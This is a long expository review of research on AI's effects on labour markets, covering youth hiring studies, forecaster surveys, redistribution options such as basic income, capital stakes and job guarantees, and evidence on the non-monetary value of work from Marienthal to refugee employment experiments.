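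In *Generative AI*, published by the French central bank in October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report similar results with newer data. They find that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in exposed occupations since the end of 2022. Fewer contracts are ending too, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ significantly from that at other firms. SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, mentions other American and British studies that found weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations from 2022.

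### The mix of occupations, graduates and pay

Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale measured how workers are spread across occupations, a mix that would shift quickly if AI were eliminating whole categories of work. Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) reports that the mix was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the faster change began before AI was widely used. Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025) adds that the pattern resembled the early years of the personal computer and the internet. Yale updated the analysis on 14 October 2026 and still found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

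Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used the government's monthly household survey to measure unemployment among recent graduates. The rate in June, July and August 2026 was not unusually high for summer. It had not risen significantly compared with the rates for older graduates or young people without degrees, even when Fairlie and Wu included people who wanted a job but were not counted as unemployed. The result does not show that graduates found the jobs they trained for, because a graduate who had hoped to become a programmer but works in a café counts as employed.

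Pay has changed less than hiring. A 2026 study by Davis, summarised by Karger and colleagues, found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI has grown more slowly than in the rest of the economy since late 2022, but that wages there have not fallen. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed workers, though their data leave out bonuses and shares.

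AI could have had an effect even if wages are stable. If AI took over both simple and difficult tasks, the opposite effects on pay that Autor and Thompson describe could cancel out. Employers are also reluctant to cut wages, so they may first respond to AI by hiring fewer people. The same mechanism produces high unemployment in the 2030 scenarios when wages adjust slowly.

### Why the studies disagree

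Some of the conflict disappears when the results are put on the same scale. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of workers, and 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. The shortfall in their employment equals about 21 percent of their number that year:

0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 = 0.012

Even if AI caused the entire gap, the effect would therefore amount to about 1 percent of all workers over three and a half years. A change that small is easy to miss in national unemployment figures or the occupational mix. The mix would not change at all if firms hired experienced accountants instead of young ones.

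Researchers also define exposure differently. Brookings notes that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do but low on how much people use it, so an occupation's exposure group can depend on the measure. It also cites a study by Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag, who found that unemployment had risen less in exposed occupations. But official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so this method misses graduates who have never had a job, who are some of the people slower hiring hurts most.

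The Danish results are harder to reconcile with the American ones. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations, so their estimates include AI's effects on firms that do not use it, but also the effects of everything else that has happened to those occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard compare AI users with non-users, which removes many of those other causes but also any effect of AI that spreads to non-users. AI's true effect on young workers could lie anywhere between the two results, and newer AI may have effects unlike either.

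### What economists and forecasters expect

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed five groups about the future: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 percent of the experts contacted completed it, so the results may not represent those professions well.

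The survey described three levels of AI progress by 2030, based on what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone uses it. The table shows the economists' median forecasts.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance programming | Half of one-day jobs | Almost all five-day jobs | Better than any freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
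| Average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Yearly growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| Unemployment, 2050 | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| Labour share, 2050 | 52% | 50% | 45% |

Economists gave moderate or rapid AI progress a combined probability of 61 percent, but expected overall economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year. Even with rapid progress, they forecast 3.5 percent around 2050, far below the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's simulations. They explained that businesses took decades to make full use of electricity and computers, and that shortages of energy and chips could slow AI. The AI company employees and policy researchers together forecast 5.3 percent.

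The main measure of employment was labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. With rapid progress, economists expect it to fall from 62 percent in early 2026 to 55 percent in 2050. Some of that would happen anyway as the population ages, so Karger and colleagues compared it with the slow scenario, in which participation falls to 59.2 percent:

(62 − 55) − (62 − 59.2) = 4.2 percentage points

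By this calculation, AI accounts for 60 percent of the fall, which they describe as roughly half, or about 10 million workers. Unemployment stays near 6 percent in the same scenario because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

The medians leave out much of the economists' uncertainty. Taken together, their forecasts imply about a 14 percent chance that participation would be below 45 percent in 2050 if progress were rapid. A drop that large would mean tens of millions fewer people in the workforce.

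### Whether the dispute is about AI or about economics

The researcher Tom Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by breaking down the variation in economists' forecasts by source. About 60 percent of the variation in forecasts of labour force participation in 2050 was uncertainty within each economist's own forecast, and another 40 percent was disagreement about what would happen at a given level of AI progress. Disagreement about which level AI would reach accounted for only 0.2 percent.

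That last figure is probably too low, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 while the forecasts are for 2050. Two economists could agree about 2030 but expect very different AI twenty years later, and the method would count this as a disagreement about economics. Respondents may also have imagined different AI abilities within the same scenario. Still, the finding has some independent support, since a separate panel in February 2026 thought rapid progress more likely than these respondents did but made almost the same economic forecasts.

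*The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) identifies two disputes, over how fast AI will improve and spread and over how quickly new jobs will appear. A Wall Street Journal survey of a panel of economists suggests that they are mostly divided over adoption and new jobs. All who answered expected AI to raise productivity, but five expected fewer jobs, eight expected no change and two expected more. In *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, Chandar explains that he predicted fewer jobs mainly because he expects people to become rich enough to work less. Lower participation in the workforce could therefore mean that people cannot find work or that they no longer need it, and the two would call for very different policies.

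### Policy preferences and the economists' appeal

The respondents also judged six policies. The table shows support for five of them.

| Policy | Economists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 72% | 79% |
| More generous unemployment insurance | 62% | 64% |
| 1,000 dollars a month for every adult | 37% | 48% |
| Tax on heavy users of electricity for AI | 31% | 55% |
| Guaranteed government job | 14% | 57% |

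The sixth policy was large federal spending on AI research and infrastructure, which economists expected to raise growth the most. They expected the job guarantee to raise labour force participation the most but supported it least, so their preferences depended on more than employment. The public was four times as likely as the economists to support guaranteed jobs. Pessimism cannot explain this gap, because the public's forecasts for growth and participation in 2050 were slightly more optimistic than the economists'.

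In July 2026 more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed an open letter saying that institutions "must act now". Some executives of AI companies also signed it. According to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), the letter warns that AI could bring a transformation larger and much faster than the Industrial Revolution, with large-scale job losses among the risks. It calls for incentives and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

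Brookings, by contrast, considers the evidence inconclusive and argues that it is too early to claim that AI has harmed particular groups. The two positions are compatible, since the letter is about the next ten years and Brookings argues that present data are a weak guide to the future. Brynjolfsson and colleagues did their research, which found no widespread displacement, at the same Stanford laboratory that organised the letter.

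The main disagreement is about whether governments should act before the effects are clear. Retraining programmes and new forms of insurance take years to set up, so a government that waited for high unemployment would be too late to help many of the people affected. But acting on a wrong diagnosis can waste money or do harm. For example, if high interest rates or the aftermath of the pandemic caused most of the slowdown in hiring, discouraging firms from using AI would do little for young people. Tawil recommends collecting better data and running trials of practical training and wage insurance, which pays displaced workers part of the difference when they take a job at lower pay. These trials cost little if the job losses never come, but wage insurance helps only people who can find another job.

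## How people would get an income if wages shrank

Wages pay people for what they produce and also spread income across a population that mostly owns little capital. If machines took over most production, something else would have to spread the income. The alternatives include government cash payments, part-ownership of the machines, publicly funded jobs, and more bargaining power for those still in work. These would have to provide more income the further total wages fell.

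### A smaller share of a larger economy

In the extreme scenario for 2030, labour's share of income drops from 60 percent to about 45 percent, but workers as a group lose nothing because output is 32 percent higher than without AI. The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, stresses that the two changes cancel out:

0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60

When they do not cancel out, the same reasoning gives the transfer that would make up workers' loss. With *G* for output relative to an economy without AI:

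Transfer as a share of output = 0.60 / *G* − labour share

Tabarrok's summary in Marginal Revolution, *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026), compares three views of AI. He assumes that output per person would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, output after ten years is 34 percent larger than it would have been, and labour's share of income can fall to 45 percent before workers need a transfer. At 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent.

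| View | Yearly growth | Labour share after ten years | Transfer needed, share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic economist | 2.1% | 56.6% | 2.7% |
| Optimistic economist | 4.1% | 51.4% | None |
| Technology optimist | 10% | 22.9% | 5.3% |

In the last row, capital owners receive more than three quarters of all income, but about a twentieth of output would be enough to compensate workers as a group.

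The argument gets weaker as labour's share approaches zero. At a share of 1 percent, output would have to be sixty times what it would have been without AI for total wages to hold steady. If wages disappeared altogether, replacing them after ten years of 10 percent annual growth would take 28 percent of output, a larger share than the American federal government now spends.

The argument also concerns totals, which don't show how individual workers would fare. In the extreme scenario, workers outside the cognitive occupations gain what office workers lose, and Tabarrok reports that restoring total pay in the cognitive occupations would take about 9 percent of output. Korinek and colleagues see no precedent for compensation on that scale. Tabarrok thinks this is too pessimistic, because over ten years many accountants will retire and young people will choose nursing instead. He also notes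 that American unemployment benefits reached about 2.5 percent of output in 2020, and that Britain paid slaveowners roughly 5 percent when it abolished slavery. But both payments were temporary and well below 9 percent, so they are weak evidence that a government could pay that much every year.

### Where the money could come from

Rich countries raise most of their revenue from labour income. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) warn that this tax base may shrink just when the need for redistribution is greatest.

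Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, calculated how four AI scenarios would affect the American budget over thirty years if Congress changed nothing. Without any extra effect from AI, official projections show federal debt rising from 101 percent of output in 2026 to 175 percent.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Extra output after 30 years | Debt after 30 years |
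|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gains | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 16% | 136% |
| Inequality rises | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 16% | 126% |
| Workers lose jobs and struggle to find new ones | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 16% | About 126% |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 35% | 126% |

The last scenario has about twice as much extra output as the second but the same debt, because the government taxes capital lightly. Dynan and colleagues estimate that the government would collect about 10 percent of the income from new investments and 28 percent of the income from existing assets and exceptional profits. With half the extra income from each source, the average is 19 percent, which they lower to 15 percent to allow for evasion. Households in the richest fifth pay 25.9 percent of their total income in tax. If the extra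 income were taxed at that rate, debt in the last scenario would fall to 81 percent of output, below its present level.

The table also overstates the improvement. In the first scenario, 30 of the 39 points come from government spending growing more slowly than the economy. For example, once people retire, the law ties their pensions to prices, so they would fall behind workers. If Congress kept spending in line with the economy, as it usually has, that would use up much of the money before any new transfers were paid.

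Higher taxes on capital would raise money from the growing share of income that went to its owners. They would also discourage investment, and capital can move abroad unless countries act together. Less capital could also hurt people who still have jobs, because in the 2030 scenarios the average wage rises only if the supply of capital expands easily.

A consumption tax avoids some of this, because owners pay it when they spend their profits, including profits they made before the tax existed. Korinek and Lockwood propose using one to fund cash payments to everyone. Tabarrok would use one to replace payroll taxes, which raise revenue equal to about 6 percent of output. When workers receive 45 percent of income and do a similar share of the spending, each dollar moved from payroll to consumption taxes leaves them 55 cents better off. The swap would not help people without wages, who would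 pay more for groceries and have no payroll tax to save. As labour's share of income shrank, there would also be less payroll tax to cut.

Some proposals would tax AI directly, for instance by charging for computing capacity or for each unit of text a model processes. Such a tax would make AI more expensive for a mechanic who uses it to diagnose faults as well as for an employer who wants to replace her. If it covered only AI companies, the government would have to decide which companies counted. Some supporters favor the tax partly because it would slow AI down and give people time to adjust. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) lists levies on AI use among the options for a severe disruption, but does not yet endorse any of them.

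### Cash payments

A universal basic income is a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work. Dynan and colleagues calculate that paying each American 15,000 dollars a year, slightly less than the poverty line for a single person, would cost more than 5 trillion dollars. That is nearly as much as the federal government spends on everything except defence and interest, and roughly 16 percent of output. In their "capital wins" scenario, the extra income from AI makes up 26 percent of output after thirty years. If the payments grew with the economy, they would take about three fifths of that extra income.

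Replacing existing benefits would reduce the cost, but Hilary Hoynes and Jesse Rothstein found that it would move money from poor, old and disabled people to middle-income adults without children. Paying only people with low incomes would also cost less, but they would lose part of the payment whenever they earned more, which would give them a reason to work less.

Unconditional payments do not penalise earning, but people may still work less because they need the money less. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the most detailed American test, a trial conducted with the research group OpenResearch. For three years, 1,000 randomly chosen people received 1,000 dollars a month, while 2,000 others received 50 dollars a month. All were between 21 and 40 and had low incomes, and the larger payment raised the average household's income by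 about 40 percent.

Recipients were 3.9 percentage points less likely to be in the labour force than the control group and worked one to two hours less a week. Their partners' hours fell by about as much. For each dollar a household received, its other income was 29 cents lower than it would have been. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Their spells without work lasted somewhat longer, but they did not find better jobs. Vivalt and colleagues found no significant increase in new businesses or completed degrees. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that the reduction in work seemed to be concentrated among people under 30, but the differences between age groups are not statistically reliable.

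Alaska has made smaller payments for much longer. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund that invests its oil royalties. The dividend was 1,606 dollars in 2019. *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) compared Alaska with a weighted combination of other states that resembled it before the dividend began. It found no change in employment, but the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu suggest that some people worked less, but that residents spent their dividends in local shops and services, which created jobs there. A trial that pays a thousand people scattered across two states cannot detect this effect on jobs.

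Other American trials are harder to interpret. Landry (2024), in *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, concludes that on average they did not appreciably reduce work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (2026), a review from the American Enterprise Institute, found an average increase in employment of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials, but a decrease of 3.2 points in the four largest. Many of the small trials also lost track of many participants, so the large ones deserve more weight. The large trials suggest a moderate reduction in work.

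All of these payments were too small or ended too soon to replace a career. Someone who expected 1,000 dollars a month for life might leave work more readily than someone who knew the money would stop after three years. But people working less would harm society less if machines could do the jobs they left, so it matters most during the transition, while the economy still needs workers and their taxes help pay for the transfers.

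### Shares in the machines

People could also receive income from capital they own. Autor and Thompson favour "universal basic capital", which would give everyone a substantial stake in productive assets from birth. This would work as insurance, because the assets would gain value if automation moved income from labour to capital. If wages didn't fall, people would have both wages and income from capital. The shares would come with voting rights, and recipients could not immediately sell them to wealthy buyers.

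Norway invests its oil income in a public fund worth more than 1.7 trillion dollars, or over 300,000 dollars for each resident, according to The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine. At a return of 4 percent, 300,000 dollars yields 12,000 a year, the amount OpenResearch's participants received. An American fund of the same size per person would need about 100 trillion dollars, roughly three times the country's yearly output. Stakes given only at birth would also take decades to reach most adults.

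A government could buy the shares with borrowed money, but it would be betting that they would earn more than the interest on its debt. It could also use tax revenue, or have companies pay a tax in new shares. A one-time share tax would do little to discourage later investment, unless investors expected another one. Dynan and colleagues point out that companies can reduce their taxes by moving profits abroad, but have no such reason to hide profits from shareholders, and the government would be a shareholder. However, politicians might use the fund to favour particular companies. If the shares were in individual accounts instead, people could make their own investment decisions, but might make bad ones.

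Anthropic recommends individual accounts, partly funded with shares in AI companies, for children first and later for young adults and workers in exposed occupations. It wants the accounts to start before disruption is visible, because investments need time to grow, and it concedes that the accounts could not replace wages lost soon. Windfall Trust's *Brief #14* notes that Anthropic has not promised any of its own shares, and that promising some when it goes public would help show whether the proposal is a commitment or "cheap talk".

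### Public jobs and bargaining power

Under a job guarantee, people still work for their income, but the government pays their wages. In the 1930s the Civilian Conservation Corps and the Works Progress Administration each employed about 3 million Americans, in a labour force of about 50 million. Construction now takes more skill and equipment than it did then, so Dynan and colleagues suggest that guaranteed jobs provide care for children and old people, which many families want but cannot afford.

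In their "capital wins" scenario, about 10 million people lose their work. Paying each of them 40,000 dollars a year would cost 400 billion dollars, less than a tenth of the cost of the basic income described above. But the guarantee would attract people from private jobs that paid less, so employers would have to raise wages or lose workers. If machines became better at care too, the government would be paying people mainly to keep them busy. It could instead spread the remaining work by encouraging earlier retirement and shorter weeks, though this helps only if displaced workers can do the work that others give up.

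Wage insurance seems to work fairly well while there are still private jobs to move into. Autor and Thompson describe an American programme that paid people who lost their jobs to foreign trade half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years. Eligible workers found jobs about three months sooner than comparable workers and earned around 18,000 dollars more over four years, not counting the payments. Lower spending on unemployment benefits and higher tax revenue covered the cost. Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

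Josh Bivens and Ben Zipperer think the emphasis on technology is a distraction. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (Economic Policy Institute, 2024), they blame slow wage growth on political decisions that weakened workers, such as letting unions decline and the federal minimum wage lose value. On their view, the best policy for AI would be to strengthen workers' bargaining position.

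This would cost the government little, and it need not destroy jobs where few employers compete for workers. In the earlier example, a baker who added 180 dollars a day to the bakery's income received only 120 because there was no other employer in town. A union could win the baker the other 60 dollars without giving the bakery a reason to dismiss anyone. But if a machine could do the baker's work for 100 dollars a day, higher pay would give the owner a stronger reason to buy it. Bargaining power can therefore protect workers well while employers need them, but it cannot replace lost wages after that unless unions or the law also restrict the machines.

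### Whether the payments would last

Transfers and public jobs also depend on governments being willing to keep paying for them. In The Intelligence Curse, Drago and Laine argue that governments and companies invest in people for two reasons: people produce income for them, and people can remove them from power. A government funded by taxes on workers gains from building schools, because educated workers earn more. If nearly all its revenue came from a few AI companies, it would lose that reason to build them. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would gain nothing by paying them. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxed AI heavily to support its people could fall behind countries that did not.

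Autor and Thompson also worry about how voters see one another. American politicians tend to treat workers as contributors with a right to make demands, and to attach punitive conditions to help for working-age adults without jobs. Autor and Thompson fear that a democracy in which most citizens seemed to be claimants "might not survive for long", and that the crisis could come while many people still had work. Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, expect inequality to damage democracy by giving the rich more influence and by making everyone else discontented.

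Oil states already have governments that do not depend on their people's work. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than 8,000 dollars per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths among young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea. Most people in Equatorial Guinea remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the oil money.

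*From Rents to Welfare* (Eibl and Hertog, 2023) attributes such differences to rulers' fear of subversion. Oman's rulers faced serious subversion in the 1960s and 1970s and used welfare to win people over. This supports half of the intelligence curse argument, since the state did not need these people's work but supported them because they could threaten it. Drago and Laine expect AI surveillance and cheap drones to remove that threat, which would leave people in autocracies with very little leverage.

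Norway is the best counterexample. Oil provides about 30 percent of the state's revenue, yet Norwegians have an excellent welfare system and a large public fund. Drago and Laine accept this, but stress that Norway was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil. They cite a study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, which found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway could tax its oil heavily because the oil could not leave, whereas AI companies can build their data centres elsewhere, so the comparison with oil is too optimistic about taxation. But rich democracies would already have a broad electorate and tax system when AI arrived, which most oil states never had, and in that respect the comparison is too pessimistic. Researchers still disagree about how much of the political damage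 in oil states comes from oil.

Pensioners in democracies clearly show that people without economically useful work can keep large transfers for decades if they vote. Most pensioners do no paid work, yet Social Security, the American public pension, has more political protection than almost any other benefit. But Dynan and colleagues explain that Americans regard the pension as something retirees earned by working and paying payroll taxes. Workers also expect to receive it themselves one day. A 30-year-old who had never had a job could not claim to have earned an income this way, and replacing payroll taxes, as Tabarrok suggests, might weaken that claim for everyone else. Universal payments would have a different advantage, because nearly every voter would receive them.

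Several economists think owning capital would be safer than relying on transfers. A narrow majority in Congress can cut a benefit, but taking away shares that people own is legally and politically harder. Trammell and Patel (2025) go further and argue that political power will follow economic power, so power will stay widely spread only if capital is. But shares are safe only as long as courts and governments respect property. An autocrat could seize them as easily as stop a payment, so people who own shares would still need a democratic government.

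People would have the most leverage to demand either while employers still needed them. Dynan and colleagues warn that waiting for proof that income is shifting to capital could rule out some policies, because the owners who gained from the shift would be better able to resist them. They suggest starting small now, or passing laws that take effect automatically, for instance when capital's share of income crosses a threshold. Anthropic uses unemployment as the main signal, with stronger measures when it reaches about 10 percent and new forms of redistribution when it exceeds historical peaks. Windfall Trust thinks hiring and labour force participation would be better signals. The slowdown in hiring young Americans since 2022 supports this, because it would not have set off either of Anthropic's unemployment triggers.

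## What work gives people besides pay

Jacobs (2026) explains in *What is Work For?* that standard economic theory treats work purely as a cost that people bear in exchange for money. The lowest wage at which someone will take a job, called the reservation wage, measures that cost, and in the textbook case it is above zero. By this reasoning, a transfer that fully replaced a lost wage would leave people better off, because they would have the same income and more free time.

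The Austrian social psychologist Marie Jahoda thought a job provides much more than pay. She called pay the manifest function of employment, because it is the reason people give for working, and described five latent functions that nobody plans. Working hours structure the day and the week. A job brings regular contact with people outside the family and a share in a purpose larger than one's own life. It gives people status, since others respect almost any job more than unemployment. It also keeps them active, which Jahoda thought people rarely manage without goals that someone else sets.

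### The unemployed village

Jahoda's theory grew out of a study of Marienthal, a village of about 1,500 people near Vienna that depended on a single textile factory. Migrant Knowledge (2020) describes a politically active community with a workers' library, several clubs and eager newspaper readers. Then the factory shut down during the Great Depression. A team under the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld studied the village from November 1931 to May 1932, when unemployment affected about three quarters of the families, according to the University of Graz's *The Marienthal Study*. Jahoda wrote most of the resulting book.

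The villagers did less even though they had more free time than ever. The psychologist Oscar Oeser reported that 88 of 100 men carried no watch, that people came late even to meals and that hardly anyone read books or newspapers. The researchers classified 69 percent of the families as resigned, 23 percent as unbroken and 8 percent as broken, meaning that the parents no longer looked after the children or kept up appearances. According to Routledge's *Marienthal*, one of the book's main theses was that long unemployment makes people so apathetic that they stop using even the few opportunities they have left.

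But the villagers had lost their income as well as their work, and poverty alone can make people ill and discourage them from planning. Some of the men may have sold their watches because they needed the money. The psychologist David Fryer later argued that financial strain causes most of the harm. *Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (Chan, Bales and colleagues, 2026), a review by four researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, cites an Australian study that tested both theories on unemployed people. Financial strain predicted their wellbeing best. Status, time structure and shared purpose also mattered, but social contact and activity did not.

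*Employment status, psychological needs, and mental health* (Paul, Scholl and colleagues, 2023) pooled the research on Jahoda's theory. Employed people scored higher than unemployed people on all five latent functions, and these functions and income together accounted for 19 percent of the variation in mental health. These are correlations, though, and depression can itself make people feel that their days lack structure or that they are useless.

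### Holding income constant

Economists try to separate the two losses by following the same people over time. Winkelmann and Winkelmann (1998), in *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?*, used 20,944 answers from a yearly survey that asked West German men aged 20 to 64 how satisfied they were with their lives, from 0 to 10. The answers covered 1984 to 1989. Satisfaction fell by 1.19 points on average when a man went from a job into unemployment, compared with 0.10 points for men who stayed employed. Men who found work again gained 1.12 points.

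Any tendency for unhappy people to lose their jobs explains little of the drop. In 1984, men who later became unemployed rated their lives at 7.3 on average, almost as high as the 7.6 average for all employed men. Men who were already unemployed averaged 5.6.

Winkelmann and Winkelmann then estimated how unemployment and household income each change the odds that a man rates his life at 8 or more. Becoming unemployed with no change in income lowers the logarithm of the odds by 0.96. Income has a coefficient of 0.13, so halving it lowers the logarithm of the odds by much less:

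0.13 × ln 2 = 0.09

On these figures, losing the job does about ten times as much harm as losing half the household's income. Winkelmann and Winkelmann's earlier *Happiness and Unemployment* (1995) put the non-financial share of the harm from unemployment at well over three quarters.

The income estimate is probably too low. Taken literally, it means that a household's income would have to rise more than a thousandfold to make up for one lost job. People often report their income inaccurately, and a single month's income does not capture lost savings or worry about future bills, so the method counts some financial harm as non-financial. But even at the top of the estimate's margin of error, halving income would lower the log-odds by only 0.17. Most of the harm therefore seems to come from something other than the immediate loss of income.

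Chan and colleagues cite research in which unemployed people's mood was, on average, about the same as that of employed people, because leisure is more pleasant than most work, but they were unhappy with their lives as a whole. Losing a job can also severely harm physical health, even in a country with generous benefits. After plant closures in Denmark, the death rate among workers who lost their jobs was 79 percent higher in the first year and still 11 percent higher twenty years later.

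### Paid work compared with cash

An experiment can separate the effects of work from those of income more cleanly by giving some people a job and others the same money without one. Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) did this in *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, who could not legally take formal jobs there. They randomly assigned 149 camp blocks, with five participants in each, to three groups.

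| Group | Blocks | Weekly payment | What participants did for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 33 | 50 taka | Answered a short survey |
| Cash | 33 | 450 taka | Answered a short survey |
| Work | 83 | 450 taka on average | Also worked about three days a week |

The job lasted eight weeks and took about two and a half hours a day. Workers walked through their block four times a day and recorded what fifteen of their neighbours were doing. The larger payment, worth a little over five dollars, was more than twice the average participant's savings.

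Hussam and colleagues combined measures of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, control over one's life and stability into one index. Work raised the index by 0.21 units relative to the control group. Cash raised it by 0.06, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The difference between work and cash was highly significant. Work reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, while a year-long counselling programme in the same camps reduced it by 0.15. The workers also did better on memory and arithmetic tests, which makes it less likely that they reported better well-being just to please the interviewers.

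After the eight weeks, Hussam and colleagues offered the workers one more week. They report that 66 percent were willing to work for nothing, even if it meant giving up a cash payment. These refugees had a reservation wage below zero, which contradicts the textbook view that people dislike work and must be paid to do it. Some may have hoped that the work would lead to another job. To test this, the researchers gave half of the participants a certificate they could show to employers, but the certificate did not improve wellbeing any further.

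The experiment supports Jahoda's conclusion more than her explanation. Workers given a calendar of their working days did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week, and the job barely changed how much people talked to others. The clearest difference was in how valuable participants felt to their families. Men ranked themselves higher in the family when they worked and seemingly lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both cases.

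Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results elsewhere. Only 11 percent of their participants had worked in the previous month, and 78 percent had symptoms of depression at the start. The job was easy, part-time and secure for eight weeks. The study shows that some work is worth a lot to people who have almost no work, but a full-time worker might still be happy to give up a few hours.

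### A job guarantee in Marienthal

Marienthal, the site of mass unemployment in the 1930s, is now part of the town of Gramatneusiedl. From October 2020 to March 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every Gramatneusiedl resident who had been out of work for at least nine months. Most participants joined a new social enterprise that did gardening, carpentry, renovation and childcare, and others took subsidised jobs with ordinary employers. Residents could decline, but everyone who was offered a job after the programme's training accepted.

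In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) sorted the first 62 participants into pairs of similar people and randomly chose which member of each pair would start work four months before the other. They surveyed both groups in February 2021, when only the early group had started. The table shows scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better. The last column gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gain at least this large.

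| | Waiting group | Early group | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.3% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | 16% |
| Time structure | 0.67 | 0.72 | 17% |

General wellbeing rose from 0.58 to 0.73, though symptoms of anxiety and depression hardly changed. Kasy and Lehner also compared participants with unemployed people in similar towns and found that most of the benefits lasted into later years.

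The trial does not separate the effects of work from those of pay, because the early group's average income was 392 euros a month higher, at 1,280 euros. Only 43 people answered these questions, too few to rule out a moderate effect on time structure or purpose. The survey also took place during the pandemic, when a job may have offered less company than usual. Still, of Jahoda's five functions, recognition improved most in the trial, and the refugees' main gain was a stronger sense of their value to their families. Both results suggest that a job's effect on how people see their place among others matters more than the structure it gives their time.

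### People who are out of work but not unemployed

Evidence from retired people also casts doubt on the idea that everyone needs what a job provides. Paul and colleagues found that retirees lack the latent functions of work almost as much as unemployed people do. Yet in the studies that Chan and colleagues review, more than 90 percent of American retirees are satisfied with their lives. One study followed people into retirement and found little change in wellbeing for about 70 percent, a dip and a recovery for 25 percent, and an improvement for 5 percent. It included only people who lived at least eight years after retiring, so it probably missed some who did badly.

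Chan and colleagues attribute the difference between groups to three factors: whether people chose to stop working, whether they have substitutes for what work gave them, and what others expect of them.

People without jobs tend to fare better if they chose not to work. Between 20 and 30 percent of retirees say they had to retire, and they report worse mental and physical health than those who wanted to, even after researchers adjust for income and earlier health. Illness and layoffs often force people to retire, so these adjustments cannot remove every other difference between the two groups. One study of mothers found the lowest wellbeing among those who stayed at home but wanted a job, below even those who worked only because they needed the money.

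In American and Swedish studies, 85 to 89 percent of lottery winners kept working. The average prize was just under 400,000 dollars in the Swedish study and 7.2 million in one of the American ones. Many winners worked fewer hours or took unpaid leave instead of quitting. The Swedish winners may have stayed partly for the money, since 400,000 dollars cannot replace a young person's salary for life, but that explanation fails for most people who won millions.

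Choosing not to work can still leave people dependent on whoever supports them. Women with their own income find it easier to leave an unhappy marriage. When couples divorce after age 50, women's standard of living falls by 45 percent on average and men's by 21 percent, partly because many women gave up paid work to raise children. A population with no income besides transfers could face a similar problem.

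Volunteering is the substitute for work with the most evidence in its favour. Chan and colleagues cite studies in which older people benefited from as little as one hour a week and gained little from doing more than two. But healthy and sociable people are more likely to volunteer, so comparing volunteers with other people may exaggerate the benefit. Substitutes may also need to exercise the mind, because early retirement appears to weaken memory and other mental abilities.

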